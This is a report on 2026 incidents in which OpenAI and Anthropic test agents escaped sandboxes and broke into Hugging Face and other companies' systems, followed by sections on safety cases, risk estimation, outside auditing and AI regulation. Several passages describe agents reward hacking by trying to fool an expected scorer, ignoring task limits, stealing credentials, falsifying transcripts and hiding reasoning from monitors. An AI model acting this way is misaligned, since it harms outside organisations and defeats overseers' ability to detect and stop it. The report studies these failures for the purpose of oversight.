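| Training, testing and tool use of the most capable models, in late September | An agent in training got past network filters, and the automatic stop failed | Repairs, attacks by test agents and a ban on internet access; training resumed on 1 October |

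OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the first case, in which ordinary use inside the company revealed problems that its tests had missed. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and tests continued in August while the largest runs stayed on hold.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions that these pauses delayed research, and estimates that the new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is false, they must pause the activity. In September the monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the training run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI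 and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*. In robotics, an integrator must test a robot's stop function before anyone relies on it.

OpenAI had said it would resume frontier training only when it was confident in its additional safeguards, and it made that judgment itself. In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported on weaknesses they had found in a trial review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the groups it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

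The voluntary guidance that US agencies issued in October 2026 also leaves the decision to the developer. According to the summary in The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, operators should check that monitors and shutdown mechanisms work before restarting agents, and resume training only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk.

### A safety case for a training run

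Frameworks originally focused on release, but the July and September incidents involved agents that OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star".

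*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to make a safety case, which explains why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. A safety case for a training run might claim that the model is unlikely to attempt anything harmful, that it could not escape if it tried, and that staff would notice and stop it in time.

OpenAI's guidelines list evidence for each of these claims. Developers should remove training tasks that reward cheating and set limits for bad test results, beyond which a run would be blocked. They should have capable models attack the sandbox, the closed environment where training takes place. Monitors should be able to pause a run automatically, and records of the agents' actions should be impossible to alter, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Staff should also be able to object before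 the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist approve the run.

The three claims can fail together. If a model learned to leave its real intentions out of its chain of thought, it could both pass the behaviour tests and avoid detection by the monitor. An engineer would treat this as a common-cause failure and would not estimate its probability by multiplying the separate failure rates.

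*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that a safety case covers a system in a given context. But a training run changes the system by giving the model new abilities, so an argument that was sound in the first week may not hold in the fourth. OpenAI concedes that new abilities make it difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a large improvement but still not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count an attempt by a model to break its limits as an incident even if a safeguard blocked it.

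The September guidelines did not cover release or internal use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. The Safety Advisory Group "may" review the company's conclusions, which is a weaker commitment than requiring the group to approve each step.

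### Can anyone put a number on the risk?

A developer could set a limit on the risk itself, as aviation regulators do, and then work out which test results and safeguards would meet it. To estimate the risk of misuse, analysts multiply the number of people who attempt an attack by their chance of success and by the harm a successful attack would do. They make this estimate both with and without the model.

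Suppose 200 groups a year attempt a cyberattack that could cause a billion dollars of damage, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success. That gives an average of 0.02 successful attacks a year. If half the groups use a new model that doubles their chances, the average rises to 0.03, which is one more successful attack per century. The model's release could also lead more groups to try, and testing the model cannot reveal how many. If 1,000 new groups try, each with the original 1 in 10,000 chance, they add another 0.1 successful attacks a year, ten times the increase from the existing groups.

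One extra disaster per century (0.01 a year) is slightly higher than the maximum dangerous failure rate allowed for a PL d stop (about 0.009 a year), and that stop protects perhaps one worker.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), by Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues, is a detailed attempt to quantify these risks. The researchers divided nine kinds of attack into steps, asked experts how models with given benchmark scores would affect each step, and ran simulations to show the range of possible results. They also used language models as simulated experts. Critics can see every assumption in the method, so they can dispute a particular number instead of a general impression. But the inputs are largely opinions, whereas engineers can measure a relay's failure rate by testing thousands of relays.

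The chance that a model will cause a disaster by its own actions is even harder to calculate, because analysts have few past cases and each new model may behave differently. Developers therefore usually describe these risks with words like "low".

### What a clean test can and cannot establish

Astra did not try to attack its surroundings in OpenAI's trap tests. If the company had run 300 of these tests, the rule of three would put the true rate of attempts below 1% with 95% confidence. At a rate just under 1%, agents that met a million similar situations a year would still make nearly 10,000 attempts.

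More tests would narrow that range, but the result would apply to real use only if the model behaved the same way there. Suppose a model exceeds its limits in 5% of real tasks, but recognises nine out of ten tests and stays within its limits in those. Testers would measure a rate of 0.5%, and extra tests would make them more confident in that wrong figure.

Machines can also behave differently when they are being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers discovered by measuring cars in ordinary driving. Volkswagen's engineers did this deliberately, but an AI model could learn to treat tests differently without anyone intending it.

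OpenAI's guidelines tell developers to track whether models recognise when they are being tested. They also advise against letting the automated graders used in training see the chain of thought, because a model penalised for writing down a plan to misbehave may learn to leave the plan out. Monitoring after release has the same purpose as measuring cars on the road, but a model may cause harm before anyone has analysed the results.

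### Who checks the developer's judgement?

A recent disagreement over one of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy shows what outsiders can add. Developers cross this threshold when AI-assisted research doubles the pace at which AI improves, which may leave them less time to prepare safeguards for each new model.

METR spent about 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR estimated that scores on Anthropic's capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed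 up its own development?*. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI. The system card for Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, as thezvi notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on its rate of progress and "what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had put that model below the threshold but called the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the company's research as a whole. They also show how much room a threshold can leave for judgement, including about whether to count expected future models. An engineer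 calculating a robot's failure rate can get the inputs wrong, but doesn't have to decide whether to include future robots.

METR accepts no payment for such work, although AI companies have given it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's reports. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the many redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That is a fair reason to withhold a research method, but a less convincing one for withholding evidence about whether a company has crossed its own safety threshold.

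Anthropic has also committed to embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work within the company. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the commitment on 12 September in a call to slow the industry down, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. McCandlish described METR's investigation as separate from this commitment but a good illustration of its value. Embedded evaluators could examine a model before release and talk to the people who trained it. But the developer can still overrule them in private unless they can also publish their findings or block a release. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes proposed principles for legislation and says that control over a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back.

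OpenAI has also acknowledged, in a statement quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, that decisions about AI development need evidence that people outside the companies "can examine for themselves". David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, including Astra's system card, doubts that rules alone will be enough. He resigned in October and argued, in a statement thezvi quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, that AI companies are not nearly careful enough and need to change their culture. His criticism recalls the Berkeley research on high-reliability organisations.

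## What went wrong when AI agents acted outside their tests in 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets for other developers. OpenAI had tried to seal the test environment off from the internet. After OpenAI disclosed the breach, Anthropic searched its own test records and found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations. No deaths or injuries have been reported, and neither company permanently lost control of its models.

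### What OpenAI had asked the agents to do

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well a model can attack software. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI says in its technical report that it ran the test with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability.

Many of the tasks were impossible. There are 198 that no model has solved, and ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of the target programs can't be attacked through the intended flaw. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. It rarely gave up on a task, and some agents had enough computing budget to continue for days.

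METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, reconstructs what followed. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone, but about 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared internal service by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released to the public.

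If OpenAI started at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the message board. That small share was enough because each agent could pass on whatever it found. Suppose each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. A trial with a single agent would almost never reveal the problem, but among 20,000 agents, two will succeed on average, and there is an 86% chance that at least one does (1 − 0.9999²⁰'⁰⁰⁰). The rest stay inside if the agents are truly separate, but if they share a message board, every agent that reads it can follow.

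The agents also divided up the work. One of them sent out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of completing the task, so the rest could learn from the result.

### What the agents reached

OpenAI's isolation failed on 8 July, when agents gained access to the public internet. They later found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and on 11 July they started to extract data from Hugging Face's live systems. They ran code on 41 of the workers that process data sets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access in several groups of computers. They collected passwords and keys for other services and downloaded four private code repositories.

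Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruders tampered with the public models and data sets on its site, and the company's own software packages were clean. This limited the harm considerably, because other developers build products on models they download from Hugging Face, and a corrupted model could have spread to them like a faulty software update.

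### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with an AI-assisted system that sorts security alerts, and cut off the intruders' access on 13 July. To reconstruct the attack, it used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked its requests. It then used an open-weight model on its own computers. When it announced the breach on 16 July, it knew that an autonomous agent system was responsible but did not know whose system it was.

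OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer, to ask whether its data was affected. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, which agents were by then attacking as well. OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them because its attacker had taken them. This exchange took place on 20 July, nine days after the agents first got into Hugging Face's systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies it as the moment when OpenAI learned that it was responsible.

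OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym runs quickly, but shutting everything down took longer. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job using that family of research models, but on 29 July it found and stopped one more version. OpenAI needed nine days to be sure it had found everything it had to stop, whereas the robot arm in the lathe shop had to stop within half a second.

### Two months of warnings

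The agents' behaviour was not new. OpenAI's report describes a series of earlier signs:

- On 12 May an agent in training left a note in the shared service asking other agents for a missing file.
- On 26 May agents reached the internet. Around that time, an internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June a security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run that was using the message board. The on-call team advised that there was no need to stop the run.
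- On 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the service and made it unavailable. Staff then discovered that someone had gained administrator control of it.
- On 7 July, after repairs, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents were on the internet again the next day.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. This was partly because different people had different information. The managers responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board, or did not grasp its importance, when they approved the repairs. AECL had made a similar mistake with the Therac-25, when it modified one switch after an overdose and told hospitals that the machine was safer. In both cases, the engineers repaired the fault they had found and restarted the system without understanding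 its wider problem.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company expanded this monitoring after it knew what the attack looked like, so detecting a new kind of attack would be a harder test.

### Why did the agents attack Hugging Face?

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted these flags for full marks, but they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag. According to METR, OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents spent days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and they attacked Hugging Face largely to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

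METR used an AI model to classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in their written reasoning when they joined the attack at its busiest time. An agent could give several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Credentials or computers that agents could share | 66 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
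| Helping other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's account puts more weight on the search for solutions. Either way, the agents were trying to get a high score without doing the task as intended, which AI researchers call reward hacking.

The agents had instructions to use only the specified flaw, and they often acknowledged in their reasoning that Hugging Face was out of bounds. One agent wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few showed more restraint, including one that refused to join because it judged the activity malicious and another that vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to private data. But in about 1,300 transcripts, METR found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried.

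Training probably contributed to this. OpenAI reviewed the research model's training and found that it had sometimes rewarded the model for exploiting its surroundings. In one case, an agent asked to recreate a hidden program got access to the original and handed in a copy. Such behaviour became more common over a training run. Agents had also learned to improvise ways of communicating when they lacked the official tool.

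### What the investigators could not establish

METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI limited their review to a period ending on 13 July, so they did not study the later attack on OpenAI's own systems. They also agreed not to assess how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. They could not run experiments on the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

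The investigators had far too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, to analyse it. METR caught the model making errors and describing the agents' conduct too charitably, and could not rule out that it had lied. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. METR found no sign that they had rewritten records on a larger scale, but successful tampering might not leave any.

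OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, although METR stated that no important redaction went unexplained. METR used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for its analysis. It also acknowledged that other developers might not invite investigators in if its report was too harsh, and that this concern had influenced some editing decisions, though it stood by its conclusions.

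The main findings are still fairly secure because OpenAI, METR and Hugging Face worked from partly different records and agree on how the attack unfolded. METR's figures for motives are much less certain because nobody had time to check the classifications carefully.

### Anthropic's three incidents

Anthropic began reviewing its own tests on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a model broke into real systems in six of 141,006 test runs. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had supplied the test environments. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were connected to it.

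| Date (2026) | Developer and model | What was affected | Harm | Cause given | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI: research model and GPT-5.6 Sol | Hugging Face's live systems | Theft of credentials, code and private data | Impossible tasks, persistent agents and inadequate isolation | 9 days until OpenAI made the connection and told Hugging Face |
| April to July | Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | One company's live systems, in four runs | Theft of credentials; access to several hundred rows of data | Unintended internet access; the fictional target shared its name with a real website | Up to about 3 months until detection, then 3 days until notice |
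| April to July | Anthropic: Claude Mythos 5 | 15 systems that ran a malicious software package | Theft of a security company's credentials and access to more of its systems | Unintended internet access; the model took a public software registry for part of the test | As above |
| April to July | Anthropic: internal research model | One company's online application | Unauthorised access | Unintended internet access; the model could not reach its fictional target | As above |

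Break-ins occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about 1 in 23,500. That rate can't be applied to other tests, because four of the six runs used the same scenario and all six depended on the same mistake about internet access. An engineer would treat that mistake as a common cause and expect more break-ins wherever it recurred.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during a cybersecurity test run by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute, which disclosed the incident on 4 August, had deliberately given the model internet access, so a faulty barrier cannot explain what happened. Anthropic paused some training for several weeks after these incidents, according to Nolan (2026).

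Other cases have attracted less attention. METR has collected 44 cases in which agents from large AI companies defied their users' wishes, escaped from tests or fabricated results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

### Who was supposed to notice?

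In a robot cell, the integrator has to check the finished installation, including how parts from different suppliers work together. Nobody made an equivalent check for Anthropic's tests. Anthropic wrote the instructions and Irregular supplied the environment, but because of a misunderstanding between them, neither knew that the machines were online. Checking every network connection before the first run could have revealed this. OpenAI, which had no such contractor, blocked direct internet access but left its agents connected to a shared service that had its own internet access.

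Both companies had evidence that they weren't using. Anthropic had left the records of the earliest incidents unexamined for about three months, and it identified all three incidents within a day of starting its review. OpenAI already had software to monitor its models' reasoning, but had focused more on agents that wrote code for its staff than on those in research and testing. Anthropic acknowledged that a test with only fictional targets can seem low-risk, although a capable agent may be dangerous even without access to sensitive data.

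In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, US Representative Casar's office objected that nothing in the company's answers suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This is a fair criticism of the monitoring before July. Anthropic looked for incidents only because OpenAI had disclosed a similar failure, and OpenAI could identify its victim partly because Hugging Face had publicly reported what happened.

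Late detection also harms the organisations affected, because a company can't cancel stolen credentials if it doesn't know they were stolen. Anthropic sent notices on 27 July, three days after finding the incidents. The two organisations it reached had not detected the intrusions, and it was still trying to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July.

### Faulty tests or agents that ignored limits?

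Anthropic initially favoured the first explanation, calling its incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (The harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks.) The models had been told to break into a target and falsely assured that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. The internal research model stopped its attack when it concluded that its target was real.

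Some evidence from OpenAI also suggests that the tests contributed to the problem. Only 22% of ExploitGym's tasks had never been solved, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In preliminary experiments, the agents' tendency to compromise outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they had the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its products. Fortune (2026) reported that Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical analysis, said the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

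Agents can disregard limits even when causing damage is not their goal. OpenAI's agents had permission to use one flaw in one program, and many continued after writing that Hugging Face was out of scope. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it was attacking was real and continued. In two of those runs, it did so after reasoning that the company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted that publishing its software package would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to the conclusion that it was in a simulation.

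By the end of August, Anthropic had moved towards this view. It blamed "a failure of operational security, as well as two alignment issues", in a statement quoted in ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. The alignment issues were motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI likewise described its agents' actions as misaligned with their assigned tasks.

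The first explanation accounts well for how the models were able to act outside their tests, and the second for what many of them did once they could. Anthropic's incidents might not have happened if the network had been configured correctly. Blaming the test alone is harder to justify at OpenAI, because similar behaviour had appeared two months earlier in ordinary training tasks, such as filling in a spreadsheet.

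The distinction affects what developers should fix. Better isolation would keep agents away from other companies' computers during a test, but customers give agents internet access on purpose. With that access, even a hundredfold reduction in the share of agents that compromise outside systems might not be enough. If 3% of 20,000 agents would do so under test conditions, the reduction would lower the number from 600 to six. Anthropic acknowledged in a later assessment of its incidents that it remains difficult to reliably identify the most worrying behaviour before a model's release.

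## Which laws and public bodies oversee the most capable AI models?

In the EU, the United States and Britain, a developer can release a frontier AI model without a regulator's approval. China requires approval before a public launch, but its officials check mainly for forbidden content. The authorities' other powers vary widely:

| Regime | Demand information | Test a model | Require an outside audit | Fine | Order a shutdown |
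|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes | Yes | No | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Can restrict or recall a model in the EU |
| California, SB 53 | Through required filings | No | No | Up to $1 million per violation | No |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Through required filings | No | No | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Through required filings | No | Yearly from 2028 | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million | No |
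| US federal testing centre | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement | By agreement | No | No | No |
| China's rules for public AI services | Yes | Yes | No, the developer may assess itself | Yes | Can suspend a service |

Governments can also rely on general laws, as the United States did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Claude Fable 5.

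### The EU's new powers

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the EU threshold, even if training is still under way. It must test the model, partly by having people attack its safeguards, and reduce any systemic risks it finds. It must also protect the model against theft and report serious incidents.

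A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, turns these short duties into detailed procedures. Signatories write a safety framework and send the Commission a report on each new model. They also promise to have independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a comparable model or they can't find anyone qualified. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Signatories can use the Code to demonstrate compliance but, unlike robot makers that follow a harmonised standard, they are not presumed to comply.

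The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and, if those leave doubts, test the model or appoint experts to test it, with access to its source code if necessary. It can then order the developer to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. These powers are less than four months old, so it is too early to judge how firmly the Commission will use them. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

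### State laws in the US

California's SB 53 applies its strictest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must follow their published safety frameworks, and Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026) puts the penalty for failing to do so at up to $1 million per violation. According to Mondaq's *California Enacts SB 53*, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, normally every three months. Reporting on internal use matters because most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI had not released.

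Under California's SB 53, the attorney general can fine a company for breaking the commitments in its safety framework, but not for making weak ones. A company can also weaken its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which a developer with $40 billion in yearly revenue earns in about 13 minutes. The EU's maximum fine for the same developer would be $1.2 billion, or about 11 days' revenue.

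New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature first passed a version that banned the release of any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Later amendments removed the ban and brought the law close to California's, so the developer decides whether to release a model.

Illinois went further in July 2026. Its law requires developers above the same $500 million threshold to hire an independent third party for a yearly compliance audit from 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). They must also publish audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The law firm Cooley, in *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), considers this part of a broader shift from disclosure towards outside verification.

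A compliance audit can show whether a developer ran the tests promised in its framework, but not whether those tests are strong enough. An auditor of robot controls can check a robot arm's stop function against performance level d (PL d), a target the manufacturer did not choose. AI auditors have no comparable target yet.

California regulated AI auditors before requiring audits. Under SB 813, one of two laws it enacted in September 2026, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire these organizations, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). Those that do may pay market rates, but the payment cannot depend on the result.

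The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and bans unregistered ones from 2029. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with a company within 12 months of auditing it. According to the official summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the final version bars them from seeking or accepting such a job only while they take part in the audit. An auditor who hopes to work for the company later therefore still has a reason to be lenient.

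All these state laws face federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, arguing that excessive state rules were holding back the industry, according to The Santa Clarita Valley Signal's *Newsom signs order requiring AI companies to prevent misuse* (2026).

### What the federal government does instead

The US Congress has passed no comprehensive law on the most capable AI models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can enforce the accord. It is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). By early November, the administration had not explained how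 it would monitor the companies, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*.

Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Clayton's job is to coordinate federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that this approach treats model safety as a national security matter that the executive branch decides in secret, at the expense of consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

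The Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, handles federal testing and examines models before release under agreements with developers. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials told the unit in June 2026 to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out a new executive order. The unit continued to test models internally.

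CAISSI has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. The White House had asked his predecessor, a former Anthropic researcher, to leave within days of starting. In November two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

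Both outcomes are possible, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which one is happening now that AI assessments are no longer published. Federal researchers publish their car crash-test data, so a buyer or a rival maker can notice if a rating looks wrong. Nobody outside government can check an unpublished AI assessment in the same way.

### Britain and China

CAISSI's budget is $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute. The British institute tests advanced models, often before release, and publishes research on their dangers. Its access to models depends on agreements with developers, and it cannot fine a company or block a release. If a developer refused to cooperate, the institute could do little more than publicise the refusal.

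China relies on its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. Officials can demand details of the training data and suspend a service. Under technical guidance issued in 2024, developers should test their models on banks of questions before release and meet set pass rates, including refusal of at least 95% of the questions that a model should not answer. Many of the risks listed in the guidance concern political content, discrimination and false information. The rules also exempt research that a company does not offer to the public, so they would not have covered a test like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack.

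### What California's experts propose

On 18 November 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, released recommendations for stronger state laws. Random Length News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026) reported that he had commissioned them in September, partly because of that attack. State agencies consulted four outside experts, including Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, and Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University. The recommendations have no legal force, but legislators can introduce bills based on them from 7 December.

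According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and the governor's announcement in Random Length News, the main ideas are:

- The state would set baseline safety standards for all developers of frontier models, with independent testing during training, development and use.
- It would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It might also assign them to developers, who now choose their own.
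- Developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models, and officials could order a shutdown in an emergency.
- Officials could limit the use of AI to design new AI, and developers would disclose how much computing power they devote to it.

Standards set by the state would fill the main gap in the Illinois audits. Assigning auditors would reduce a conflict of interest. Rif Saurous, who works for METR, told state senators in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them.

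California's proposed power to shut down dangerous AI models is the most contested idea. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control. An order would take effect at once, but the developer could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger passed.

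An order to shut down a model takes effect only as fast as the company can carry it out. In July, OpenAI needed nine days to find and stop every running version of the models behind the Hugging Face attack. The requirement to demonstrate a shutdown in advance could therefore do more good than the power to order one. Neither the requirement nor the power would help with a model whose weights anyone can download.

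Limits on AI that designs AI would be harder to apply. METR and Anthropic recently disagreed about how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Officials could more easily check a limit on computing power, but a developer might still make faster progress with the same computers.

Some of these ideas were in SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing and a way to shut models down. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and then set up a working group, which published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The group recommended outside evaluation, partly because developers do not always share how they test their models (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms,’ Experts Say*). One of its leaders, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, is now Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. He welcomed the new recommendations for advancing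 the debate on independent evaluation but did not endorse the shutdown power.

### Can lawsuits prevent accidents?

Courts mostly act after harm has occurred, but a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. A lawsuit also doesn't require a regulator to have foreseen the danger. The incentive to prevent accidents weakens when the possible harm exceeds what the company could pay. For example, if a developer worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected harm is $1 billion a year. The company can lose only $100 billion, so its own expected loss is $100 million a year. Liability alone therefore gives it a reason to spend only up to a tenth of what prevention is worth to society.

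On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order changes and make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since July.

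California is suing OpenAI under two general laws, one against unfair or fraudulent business practices and the other against public nuisances, which are harms to a community or a considerable number of people. The state cites more than 80 cases in which OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of AI agents during testing. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. No court has ruled on the claims.

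Californian courts have accepted nuisance claims over dangerous products before. In one such case, three companies that had sold lead paint or its ingredients agreed in 2019 to pay $305 million. Lead paint had poisoned many children, but no one has reported an injury from the July attack, so Bonta may have to persuade the court that the risk to the public is enough.

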